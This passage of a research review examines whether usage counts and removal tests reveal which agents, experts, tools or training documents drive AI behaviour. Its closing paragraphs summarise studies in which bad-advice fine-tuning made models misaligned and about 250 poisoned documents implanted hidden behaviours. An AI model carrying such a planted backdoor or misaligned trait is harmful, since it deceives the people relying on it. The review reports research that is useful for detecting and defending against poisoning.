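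The average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the researchers changed the agents. Leave-one-out used between a twelfth and a half as many tokens as the other method. Agreement was more stable when the team had an essential agent, such as a coordinator or the only programmer. Combinations without that agent score close to zero, which puts it at the top of both rankings. When the researchers kept the essential agent in every combination and compared only the other agents, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average.

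Leave-one-out did badly on the office benchmark, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.50 with Shapley values. Two agents in this benchmark had the same role. Removing either one changed little because the other could do its work, so most agents scored close to zero. Duplicate sources in training data cause the same problem.

Rerunning a team for every combination uses a lot of tokens, so earlier researchers asked the agents to revise their answers as if one member's contributions did not exist. Lu and colleagues tested a similar shortcut, in which a language model judges how well the team would have done without certain members. On the planning benchmark, this used about a fifth as many tokens as actually removing members, but the predictions were wrong for 30% to 52% of tasks, mostly because the judge predicted success where the reduced team failed. The judges still ranked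 the combinations fairly well in teams where members communicated only through a coordinator, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.80, but the correlations were close to zero when members could also talk to each other. GPT-5.4 was no more reliable as a judge than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

A similarly titled paper, *Agent That Matters*, reached the same conclusions about both methods using MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company. The Product Manager agent was essential, while the QA Engineer agent, which tests the code, contributed nothing or made the results worse. In MetaGPT, simulating an agent's absence even used more tokens than removing the agent.

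The choice of what to change matters as much for agents as it does for training data. When a developer can improve only one agent's instructions, an existing method picks the agent by its Shapley value under removal, but an agent can be essential to the team and still have little room for improvement. In Lu and colleagues' tests, this method gave an average success rate of 44.2%, while measuring the effect of better instructions directly gave 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley values.

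The ranking of components can also reverse depending on which behaviour is measured. Lu and colleagues studied a team of medical agents built on GPT-5-mini, replacing one agent's model at a time. Replacing the Specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but improved the team's medical ethics score more than any other replacement. Replacing the models of the Specialist and two other agents raised the ethics score by 4 points without lowering accuracy. Removing three agents, chosen by their effect on ethics, lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

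### Improving one part of a harness

In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested which part of an agent's written instructions is most worth improving. They divided the instructions into four slots, all initially empty: the agent's role, strategy, action format, and rules for checking and controlling its own behaviour. An automatic method then wrote text for one slot at a time, tried it on practice tasks, and kept it if it helped. The agent ran on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the final test consisted of 134 simulated household tasks.

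| Slots improved | Practice runs | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 32 | +3.0 points |
| Strategy | 32 | +0.7 |
| Format | 32 | +0.7 |
| Control | 32 | +11.9 |
| All four | 64 | +1.5 |

Only the gain from the control slot was statistically significant. With the new rules in that slot, the agent completed 22 tasks it had failed before and failed 6 it had completed, a net gain of 16 out of 134. The rules required the agent to avoid repeating actions that had no effect, open closed containers before taking things out, check that it was holding an object before putting it down, and stop when the task was done.

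Trying to improve all four slots together gained only 1.5 points. Each slot got only 16 practice runs, too few for the method to accept any new text, so all the slots stayed empty. Nguyen and colleagues describe the resulting instructions as identical to the original ones. If so, the gain is variation between runs, even though the model always chose its most likely word.

Leave-one-out would not have detected the control slot's value. Leaving out any one slot and improving the other three made no significant difference, because there was almost no text to remove. The slot's value appeared only when the researchers started with empty instructions and improved that slot alone.

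The size of the gain is uncertain. When the researchers spent all 64 practice runs on the control slot, the gain was 8.2 points and no longer statistically significant. In other experiments with a larger budget, it was 5.2 points, also not significant. On a simulated shopping benchmark, the method found no control rules worth keeping, even with the full 64 runs. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, saying that the household agent kept making a few mistakes that a general rule could prevent, while the shopping agent's failures had no such pattern.

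## Usage counts as a substitute for measuring a component's effect

Ablating every part of an AI system takes many runs, and outsiders usually can't do it at all. Counting how often people or programs use each part is far easier, so usage counts often stand in for importance. This works only if removing the more heavily used parts causes larger changes in the system's behaviour.

### Counting datasets, models and applications

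The traditional count for a dataset is the number of papers that use it. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied machine learning papers from 2015 to 2020 and found that researchers working on a given task were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. Across the field, datasets from a few elite institutions accounted for much of the use. Such counts don't separate training from testing, and testing on a dataset has no direct effect on a model's parameters.

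The usual counts for models are downloads and likes on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. Downloads are extremely uneven. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) sorted about 2.3 million models by downloads and took every 100,000th. The first had about 149 million downloads. The next one with any documentation had 102, and the ones after that had 30, 16 and eventually none.

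Many downloads involve no human choice. vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M during its software tests, although hardly anyone uses that model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. To reduce the problem, they counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. For many of their results, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps loading old models. This rule also excludes downloads by people who chose an old model on purpose.

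With these corrections, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, and their share has since fallen sharply. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Organisations that mostly compress or repackage other developers' models had more than 22%.

A base model's download count depends on whether it gets credit for repackaged copies and other models derived from it. If people download the base model 100 times and its compressed copies 300 times, its count is either 100 or 400. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid and use each for different analyses. Neither count measures how much of a derived model's behaviour comes from the base model. That share could be nearly all for a compressed copy and much less after heavy fine-tuning.

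Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, followed the links further, from datasets through models to finished applications. They

1. took the Hugging Face models with at least one like and added their declared ancestors, for a total of 152,246 models;
2. read the training datasets that each model or its ancestors declared;
3. searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python files containing the models' names; and
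4. checked whether the code really loaded a model or only mentioned its name.

Counting search results would overstate usage, because only 167,959 of the 194,674 code repositories with a matching name loaded a model. Excluding incomplete chains and projects with no GitHub stars, which are similar to likes, left 124,278 chains linking 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

These family trees depend on what developers choose to declare. Only 39,942 of the 152,246 models, about 26%, had a link to a named dataset. Developers may have trained the other models on the same datasets without declaring it, so a dataset's real reach could be much larger than its count. Private software doesn't appear in the chains.

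### Software that never runs

A program's list of dependencies, meaning outside libraries and models, can include parts the program no longer uses. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 323 open projects through 4,988 releases. Developers changed which AI models a project used in only 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed libraries. They tended to add models without removing the old ones, and they added some only to test a model the project already had.

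Even when a program uses a library, most of the library's code may never run during a given job. This unused code is called software bloat. According to *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022), the two most popular frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, grew by about 0.5 million and 0.4 million lines of code a year, and most of the added code stayed in place. Developers often ship this software in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs. In the paper's tests of 15 machine learning containers, bloat made up as much as 80% of a container's size. In *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025) built a tool that finds and removes unused code in frameworks' shared libraries, including code for graphics processors, which earlier work had overlooked.

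Code that never runs during a job can't change the model's answer on that job, however many times people have downloaded it. It can still slow down installation and carry security flaws, and another job may need it.

### Popularity and quality

Downloads could still be a rough guide to performance if people download the best models most. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, tested this on the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, the task of labelling a text as positive, negative or neutral. They ran the models on tweets, product reviews and financial news, sorted by difficulty.

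Without further training, the rank correlation between downloads and performance was at most 0.27. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data, the correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.21. The more popular models did slightly worse on easier texts and slightly better on hard ones.

Part of this weakness comes from how concentrated the downloads are. The top 100 models had over 99.99% of them, so the order of the other 400 depends on very small numbers. Popular models may also be good at something the test didn't cover. For example, one German sentiment model ranked 12th by downloads but 266th on the easier tweets, which were in English. The study is good evidence against choosing a model by its downloads alone, but it doesn't show that downloads carry no information about quality.

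Presentation seems to matter as well. *Learning From the Best* (2026) used 31 features of 66,909 models, such as the length of the documentation and the number of code examples, to separate popular models from unpopular ones. Given one popular and one unpopular model, its classifier would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads and 85% when it was measured by likes. The two groups differed most consistently in their documentation. Good documentation may attract users, or developers may write more of it once a model is popular, and the study can't separate the two. Likes are also hard to interpret because people may like a model for its speed, novelty or documentation instead of its accuracy, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) points out.

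### Counting inside a model

Some large language models contain parts whose use researchers can count exactly. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same layers. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of these layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If the router picks the set $\mathcal{E}_t$ for token $t$, the layer's output is

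$$y_t = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{E}_t} g_{i,t}\, f_{i,t},$$

where $f_{i,t}$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_{i,t}$ is the weight the router gives it. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per token. With perfectly even routing, each expert would handle 12.5% of tokens.

This design saves computation but not memory, because every expert must stay in memory in case the router picks it. Developers therefore want to delete the experts that matter least, and the share of tokens routed to each expert is an obvious guide to which ones those are.

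Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, compared usage counts with ablation in three models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They first measured how often each expert was active across a collection of Wikipedia text. Then, at each of 200 positions in the text, they switched off the most used of the experts the router had chosen and recorded the rise in the model's loss on the next token. They did the same with the least used one and subtracted the second result from the first. If usage predicts importance, the difference should tend to be positive.

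They repeated the test with three other statistics: the average size of an expert's output, how much that output varies, and the average weight the router gives the expert when it is active. Testing all four statistics at five layers in three models gave 60 comparisons. For each, they calculated Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. They counted a result as reliable only if it passed a significance threshold tightened to allow for the 20 comparisons per model and a second test that makes fewer assumptions about the data supported it. None of the 60 results met both conditions, and every effect was below 0.23.

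A null result could mean that 200 positions are too few to detect an effect. As a control, the researchers ranked the active experts at each position by the weight the router gave them for that token. The table compares this control with the usage rate.

| Model and ranking | Earliest layer tested | Second | Third | Fourth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, usage rate | −0.071 | −0.027 | +0.029 | +0.066 | +0.051 |
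| OLMoE, weight for this token | −0.114 | +0.095 | +0.085 | +0.164 | +0.231 |
| Qwen, usage rate | −0.131 | +0.012 | +0.111 | +0.009 | −0.001 |
| Qwen, weight for this token | +0.014 | −0.031 | +0.114 | +0.124 | +0.112 |
| DeepSeek, usage rate | −0.039 | +0.044 | +0.115 | +0.163 | +0.143 |
| DeepSeek, weight for this token | +0.075 | +0.078 | +0.068 | +0.068 | +0.098 |

In OLMoE's last layer, the control gave an effect of 0.231 with a $p$-value of 0.0013, below the threshold of 0.01. Engmann and colleagues conclude that the method can detect a real effect with 200 positions.

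The control is weaker than the researchers suggest. Its $p$-value on the second test was 0.019, which misses the same threshold. One of the 60 main comparisons, for how much an expert's output varies in Qwen's last layer, had a nearly identical effect of 0.222. The researchers dismissed it because the two tests disagreed, and by that rule the control fails too. Of the 60 effects, 44 were positive, including 14 of the 15 for output size. The comparisons aren't independent, but this pattern looks more like a weak relationship that 200 positions are too few to establish than like no relationship. The evidence for the usage rate is weaker, with 10 of 15 effects positive. The researchers say only that no statistic was reliably positive, not that the true effects are zero.

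The test is also limited because it compares only experts that are already active, so it measures the harm per use but not how often that harm occurs. Suppose expert A handles 20% of tokens and removing it raises the loss by 0.01 on each of them, while expert B handles 1% of tokens and removing it raises the loss by 0.05 on each. Removing B does five times as much harm per use, but removing A raises the average loss over all tokens by 0.002, compared with 0.0005 for B. A usage count could therefore help someone choose an expert to delete permanently, even if it is useless in this audit.

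### Choosing which experts to delete

Deleting experts, known as pruning, tests the counts more directly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, write most of the common scoring rules as one formula. For expert $j$, which handles $N_j$ tokens in a sample of text, the score is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{N_j^{\,b}} \sum_{t:\, j \in \mathcal{E}_t} g_{j,t}^{\,\alpha}\, \|f_{j,t}\|^{\beta}.$$

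Here $\|f_{j,t}\|$ is the size of the expert's output. Setting $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 gives the number of tokens the expert handles. Setting all three to 1 gives REAP, a rule from *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025). REAP multiplies the router's weight by the size of the output and averages this over the tokens the expert handles, so an expert doesn't score higher just because the model uses it often.

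Suppose one expert handles 100 tokens with a weight of 0.1 and an output of size 2, and another handles 10 tokens with a weight of 0.5 and an output of size 4. A frequency rule deletes the second expert because it handles fewer tokens. REAP deletes the first because its score, weight times output size, is 0.2, while the second expert's is 2.

How well frequency works depends greatly on the text used for counting. Liu and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without retraining it, then tested it on programming problems, where the complete model scored 0.871.

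| Scoring rule | Scored on general web text | Scored on code |
|---|---|---|
| Usage frequency | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| REAP | 0.599 | 0.852 |
| Average output size | 0.868 | 0.871 |

Experts that the model rarely uses on web text are evidently essential for writing code. The model pruned by web-text counts scored almost as well as the full model on multiple-choice questions (0.732 compared with 0.737), so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage to its coding ability. Pruning by usage counts from code instead preserved nearly all of that ability. Even with text that matched the task, usage frequency was seldom the best pruning rule. It had the worst average rank of nine rules in three of the six comparisons on coding and mathematics.

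The weakness of frequency is clearest when developers prune heavily. Lasby and colleagues measured average scores on two programming benchmarks.

| Model | Experts removed | Complete model | Pruned by frequency | Pruned by REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 25% | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 50% | 0.581 | 0.470 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion | 25% | 0.660 | 0.544 | 0.650 |
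| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion | 50% | 0.660 | 0.011 | 0.644 |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 25% | 0.659 | 0.303 | 0.664 |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 50% | 0.659 | 0.062 | 0.646 |

Removing the least-used quarter of the smallest model's experts worked as well as removing the quarter chosen by REAP. Removing the less-used half of Qwen3-Coder's experts destroyed its ability to program, while removing a different half, chosen by REAP, left that ability nearly intact. The larger models' results come from single runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

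These results also count against part of Engmann and colleagues' interpretation. They argue that pruning by usage statistics works because the early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of experts is harmless. To support this, they switched off seven of the eight active experts at a single position in one OLMoE layer. In the early and middle layers they tested, this raised the average loss by at most 0.083, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 8%. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, mostly because it rose sharply at a minority of positions.

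Pruning removes experts from every layer and for every token, and at that scale it matters a great deal how the experts are chosen. When Liu and colleagues used web text to prune a quarter of the experts from a later version of OLMoE, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 0.682 to 0.033 when they selected experts by frequency of use, and to 0.208 when they selected by average output size. The redundancy that protects a model from a single local removal is evidently not enough when thousands happen at once.

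### Tool calls and accuracy

For an agent, the natural count is how often it calls a tool. The agent ablations in the previous section switched tools off in a finished system, whereas Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, studied tool use during training. Their 7-billion-parameter agent answers questions about the positions of objects in photographs and can zoom in on part of a picture. It could already use the zoom tool and did so in about 20% of its attempts. The researchers then trained it further by reinforcement learning in five ways.

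| Training | Tool use at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 2% | 59.2% |
| Same, with the tool banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Extra reward for correct answers that used the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Encouragement to vary its attempts | 3% | 62.9% |
| Encouragement to vary, with the tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

Before this training the agent's accuracy was 54.5%, so it improved even though it almost stopped using the tool. Raising tool use from 2% to 100% increased accuracy by only 0.7 points. With the extra reward, the agent zoomed in about three times as often as under ordinary training, but the areas it chose for a given question overlapped just as much. The additional calls therefore mostly showed it the same parts of the picture.

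Access to the tool still added 5.1 points when the researchers encouraged varied attempts, even though the trained agent used it only 3% of the time. They suggest that early tool use taught the agent something it could later apply without the tool. A developer who looked only at the finished agent's call log would have missed the tool's effect. The other differences, of about a point, could be variation between training runs. The order was the same on medical images, with a different agent and a wider range of tools. The agent scored 46.3% with ordinary training, 47.2% with rewards for tool use and 48.8% with varied attempts.

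### Using counts for what they measure

A count of users or dependent programs does measure reach, which is sometimes what one wants to know. Jewitt and colleagues built their chains to check whether licence notices survive as datasets and models pass from one developer to the next. Among applications using a model with a complete notice, only 5.75% kept that notice. A model's developer can use the number of downstream applications to see how many projects a missing notice could affect, regardless of how much the model contributes to any of them.

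Counting uses is also a sensible starting point when many systems share a fault. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, for example because their files can run hidden code when a program loads them. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) named in public code, across more than 5,000 repositories. One sentiment classifier had over 655,000 downloads and was named in 449 repositories and 82 deployed applications. As Nguyen and colleagues note, a flagged model poses little practical risk if nobody loads it. The count gives the number of places to check, and the danger in each depends on how the code there loads the model.

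Counts can also help a developer decide what to ablate first. A part's total effect is roughly how often the system uses it multiplied by its average effect per use, so testing the most used parts first is reasonable when the average effect is unknown. The developer should count uses on the task that matters, since counts from web text picked out the wrong experts for programming. The developer should also test some rarely used parts, because some may be indispensable when needed. If a complete record of a run shows that a piece of code never executed, the developer can skip testing it for that job. Skipping a tool that an agent never calls requires more caution, because the tool's description in the instructions may affect the agent's answers, and the agent may have learned from the tool during training.

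## Does data that appears more often in training matter more?

For training data, usage frequency is the number of times a name, a number or a fact occurs in the text. Counting these occurrences requires access to the text but no model training. Language models recall frequent facts more reliably than rare ones. But recall of a frequent fact usually depends less on any single document that mentions it, so each document can have a very small effect even when the count is high.

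### Frequency and correct answers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers below 100 occurred in the Pile, the training data of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They showed the model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply each number by every number from 1 to 50. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. Even between the neighbouring numbers 23 and 24, accuracy differed by more than 20 points. For addition, the gap between the most and least frequent tenths was 16.8 points.

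Frequency may not explain the whole gap, because the most common numbers include small and round ones that are easier to multiply. The gap also shrinks when a task is easy for the model. With eight examples, GPT-J converted decades to years almost perfectly, and frequency made very little difference. The 78-point gap was measured on GPT-J, an early model from 2021, whereas the leading models of 2026 multiply two-digit numbers easily.

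The link between frequency and factual recall has held up better. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

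These counts are imprecise. When the researchers read 300 of the documents, they found that a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% were partly relevant. Questions about rare facts might also be harder in themselves. To check this, the researchers looked at human answers to a second set of questions, and people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. But those people could read the relevant text, so the comparison doesn't show whether rare facts are harder to remember.

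Later studies confirmed the pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found it in every language it examined, and the correlation appeared early in pretraining and became stronger. In *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia alone. Their models correctly answered 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about well-known and obscure subjects. An OLMo 2 model of similar size, trained on far more text, answered 13.9%. On questions whose subject and answer often appear together, the scores were much closer in relative terms, at 66% and 74%. The researchers attribute the overall difference mostly to rare facts.

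Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. A model's design can also help. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with four designs on the same Wikipedia text and counted the sentences that contained both a fact's subject and its answer. For facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, a 208-million-parameter model with the Llama design got 29.1% right, slightly more than a 355-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design. Across all eight models, accuracy was 26% to 33% on these facts and 79% to 89% on the more frequent ones.

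### Removing the mentions

A correlation can't show that the counts themselves affect the answers. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the causal effect without changing the data or retraining. They drew a diagram of the causal relationships they assumed and used it to decide which other factors to adjust for. For each subject, they compared the two possible answers that most often appear in the same sentence as that subject.

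Being the most common companion added 18.5 percentage points to an answer's chance of being chosen by BERT-base, an early language model. Whether the exact test sentence had appeared in the training data made a difference of only 3.0 points. The most common companion is often the right answer, so the researchers included questions where it usually isn't, such as which country Paris is *not* the capital of. Their estimate is valid only if the diagram includes everything that affects both the counts and the answers, an assumption they acknowledge nobody can test.

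Retraining avoids that assumption. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web pages, then trained a second one without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The first model had already done badly on questions with few, so accuracy there had little room to fall. Removing the documents cut both the data and the length of training by about 30%, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

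Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made smaller changes. They started from early training checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, replaced some of the documents that came next, and reran 150 to 500 training steps. They repeated each run five times and tested the retrained models on facts that the original models had learned during those steps.

Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer for that kind of question. Replacing every document that mentioned either one lowered accuracy to that baseline. This meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% in the first case. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so general damage to the model can't explain the result. Documents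 that mention only Paris or only France evidently help a model learn how the two are related, although earlier training may also have contributed.

For questions without a single subject and answer to search for, Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25 and an embedding search to find the 1,000 most relevant documents per question, then replaced those documents. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that it had just learned to answer.

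| Benchmark | Original documents | Embedding results replaced | BM25 results replaced | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 84.8% | 57.1% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| SciQ (science) | 80.6% | 55.0% | 50.6% | 25.0% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 78.0% | 70.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

In exploratory tests, replacing 2,000 documents per question gave nearly the same results as replacing 1,000. The second thousand may have repeated information in other documents, or may have been less relevant.

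Removing sentences that state a fact can also fail when the model could have learned the fact in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed Persian sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, but the model still got many of the facts right in Persian. The paper therefore relied mainly on a stricter filter that removed every Persian mention of the subject.

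Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and other entities in training text with numbered labels such as PERSON184. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the altered text. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the change lowered accuracy on factual questions from 34.7% to 3.9%. When the researchers supplied text containing the answer, the model trained on altered text scored 48.5%, compared with 43.2% for the one trained on the original.

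The first result may be weak evidence that names matter, because the test may have made it inevitable. The researchers' description implies that they also replaced the names in the test questions. If so, a question about Dante became a question about a numbered person, and the model couldn't have answered it from memory, whatever it had learned. The better results with supplied text are more informative, since they suggest that the model still learned to read and use information about entities.

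The curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their results gives about 12% accuracy even for facts with no matching sentences. Their count may have missed some statements of these facts, and the models may also have guessed from related facts. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about a person's career in Italy can make a good guess at their nationality.

This may help explain why accuracy fell by only three to four points when Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that supported facts. Removal also improved some answers, which means a mention can help with one question and interfere with another. For example, after losing the sentences about Warsaw, one model no longer confused it with Prague when asked for the Czech capital.

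### Why each document matters less as the count rises

Frequent facts are easier to recall because many documents teach them, and for the same reason none of those documents matters much by itself. As an illustration, suppose accuracy rises by $b$ each time the number of relevant documents, $n$, becomes ten times larger:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\log_{10} n.$$

Removing one document then costs

$$b\log_{10}\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

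Losing one of 10 documents causes a drop of $0.046b$, about a hundred times the $0.0004b$ drop from losing one of 1,000. The table uses $b = 10$ percentage points, roughly the slope for the largest BLOOM model.

| Documents removed | Fact with 10 documents | Fact with 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.46 points | 0.004 points |
| Half | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| All but one | 10 points | 30 points |

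Whether the frequent or the rare fact suffers more therefore depends on how much one removes. Deleting one document harms the rare fact more, deleting half of the documents harms both facts equally, and deleting nearly all of them harms the frequent fact more. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining resembled the last case, which is why they found the largest drops for frequent facts. A leave-one-out test would probably have found larger drops for rare facts, if it could have measured such small effects.

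Christoph and colleagues' curve also shows this, and unlike the logarithm it works for a count of zero. The chance of a correct answer after $x$ matching sentences is

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}},$$

where a higher $\alpha$ means that the model learns more from each match. Their best model, with 360 million parameters, had an $\alpha$ of 0.12. With that value, the formula gives these figures.

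| Matching sentences | Predicted accuracy | Cost of losing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 34.0% | 0.76 points |
| 100 | 49.4% | 0.060 points |
| 1,000 | 61.6% | 0.0046 points |

The formula fits poorly for facts with many matches. It predicts only 71% accuracy for a fact with 10,000 matches, but this model got 85% of the facts with at least 1,024 matches right. Both curves also come from comparing different facts, not from removing sentences about one fact and retraining. The estimated effects are therefore rough, but the curve would have to be very different for the thousandth document to matter as much as the first.

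These shrinking effects may partly explain why, in Yu and colleagues' tests, attribution methods recovered a smaller share of a fact's documents when there were more of them. Someone who wants to remove the fact still needs to find those documents as a group, even if each one has only a small effect.

### Copies, wording and timing

Exact duplicates are the simplest case in which data's frequency and its effect differ, because a model can learn the same thing from any of the copies. A model can also learn less from a thousand copies of one sentence than from a thousand different sentences. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuned models could answer questions about a fact only if their pretraining data had included it in several wordings. Recall improved markedly when the wording was more varied.

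Repetitive text can even make a model worse. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* removed every Persian mention of a subject, then put the names back in neutral template sentences. This increased the number of mentions, but the model performed worse. The paper suggests duplication as one possible reason, citing earlier evidence that duplicates lower a model's quality and can lead it to reproduce memorised text instead of retrieving facts. Whether copies matter therefore depends on the behaviour being measured, since repetition can make a model more likely to recite a sentence without making it better at using the information in it.

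The format of other training documents matters too. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) first trained some models on the forms in which people might ask for a fact, such as lists. One version of this training used currencies, and another gave every country the capital of a different country. All the models then learned the same new capitals from the same plain statements. The models with the earlier training were better at retrieving the new capitals, even though that training covered a different subject or gave wrong answers. Every model was trained on the same number of statements of each new fact, so counting them could not have predicted the difference.

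Many counts also miss or misidentify mentions. A search for "Buffalo Bills" won't find a sentence that calls the American football team "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. Gottesman and colleagues labelled about 400 million mentions in Wikipedia with the entity each one refers to. Over 97% of the passages they retrieved with these labels were about the right entity, compared with as little as 27% for ordinary text searches. They also found that models learn facts better from passages that name the entities explicitly than from passages that refer to them indirectly, so even when a count is correct, the mentions in it can have different effects.

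Even when the number of relevant documents stays the same, their effect depends on when the model sees them. Nadkarni and colleagues moved documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a fact to an earlier part of training, in place of unrelated ones. The models learned more of those facts sooner, though not all of them. Christoph and colleagues found that models get better at learning from a given number of matches early in training, but improve little later. A model may therefore learn less from a document at the very beginning of training than it would from the same document after learning some language.

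Models can also forget facts during training, and Gottesman and colleagues' models both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. This may be partly because a model can't forget a rare fact that it never learned. Still, a model may have forgotten even a frequent fact by the end of training.

A single rare example can also matter a great deal, as some memorised pictures did in Feldman and Zhang's experiments. A developer who deleted unusual examples because they seemed too rare to matter could make the model less accurate on similar cases.

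### Skills and learned traits

A model can learn a skill from text that doesn't contain an obvious example of it, so it is hard to know which text to count. Misra and Mahowald (2024), as summarised by Sindlinger and colleagues, removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data. The model still learned that such phrases are grammatical, because related constructions remained. Patil and colleagues (2024) filtered a range of grammatical patterns out of 83 million words of Wikipedia and also concluded that models can learn from indirect evidence.

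Direct examples still matter for some patterns. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed them from much larger datasets, accuracy on three of four patterns fell to about chance level or below. However, Dai and colleagues found that accuracy also fell when they removed influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, and it fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences. Counting direct examples would not reveal this effect.

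Counting is even less useful for mathematical reasoning. Ruis and colleagues found that documents explaining how to calculate a slope influenced answers to problems with different numbers. So the number of times a particular problem appears in the data would be a poor measure of how well a model can learn the method from the data.

The same difficulty arises when a model combines facts it already knows. For example, if the training text says that someone grew up in France, went to French schools and wrote books in French, a model could infer that her native language is French even if the text never states it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found that some facts a model can recall support inferences like this while others don't. The useful facts tended to be ones that a simple linear formula could read from the model's internal state. How often the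 subjects of the facts appeared in the pretraining text did not explain this pattern.

Results for traits are mixed, but some associations depend directly on how often they appear in training. Nadkarni and colleagues took documents that mention professions stereotyped as male or female and changed the pronouns that fit the stereotype to the opposite gender, which increased the number of documents that went against the stereotype. After repeating a short part of training, both OLMo 2 models showed less gender bias when deciding which person in a sentence a pronoun referred to.

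Other traits need only a few examples, and adding more has little effect. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, training on a random 5% of the bad advice caused about as much misalignment as training on all of it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an even smaller share of the data was enough. About 250 documents could implant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The documents' share of the data was therefore a poor guide to their effect. One plausible reason is that the ordinary text contained nothing to teach a different response in the same situation, so adding more of it did not dilute the effect.

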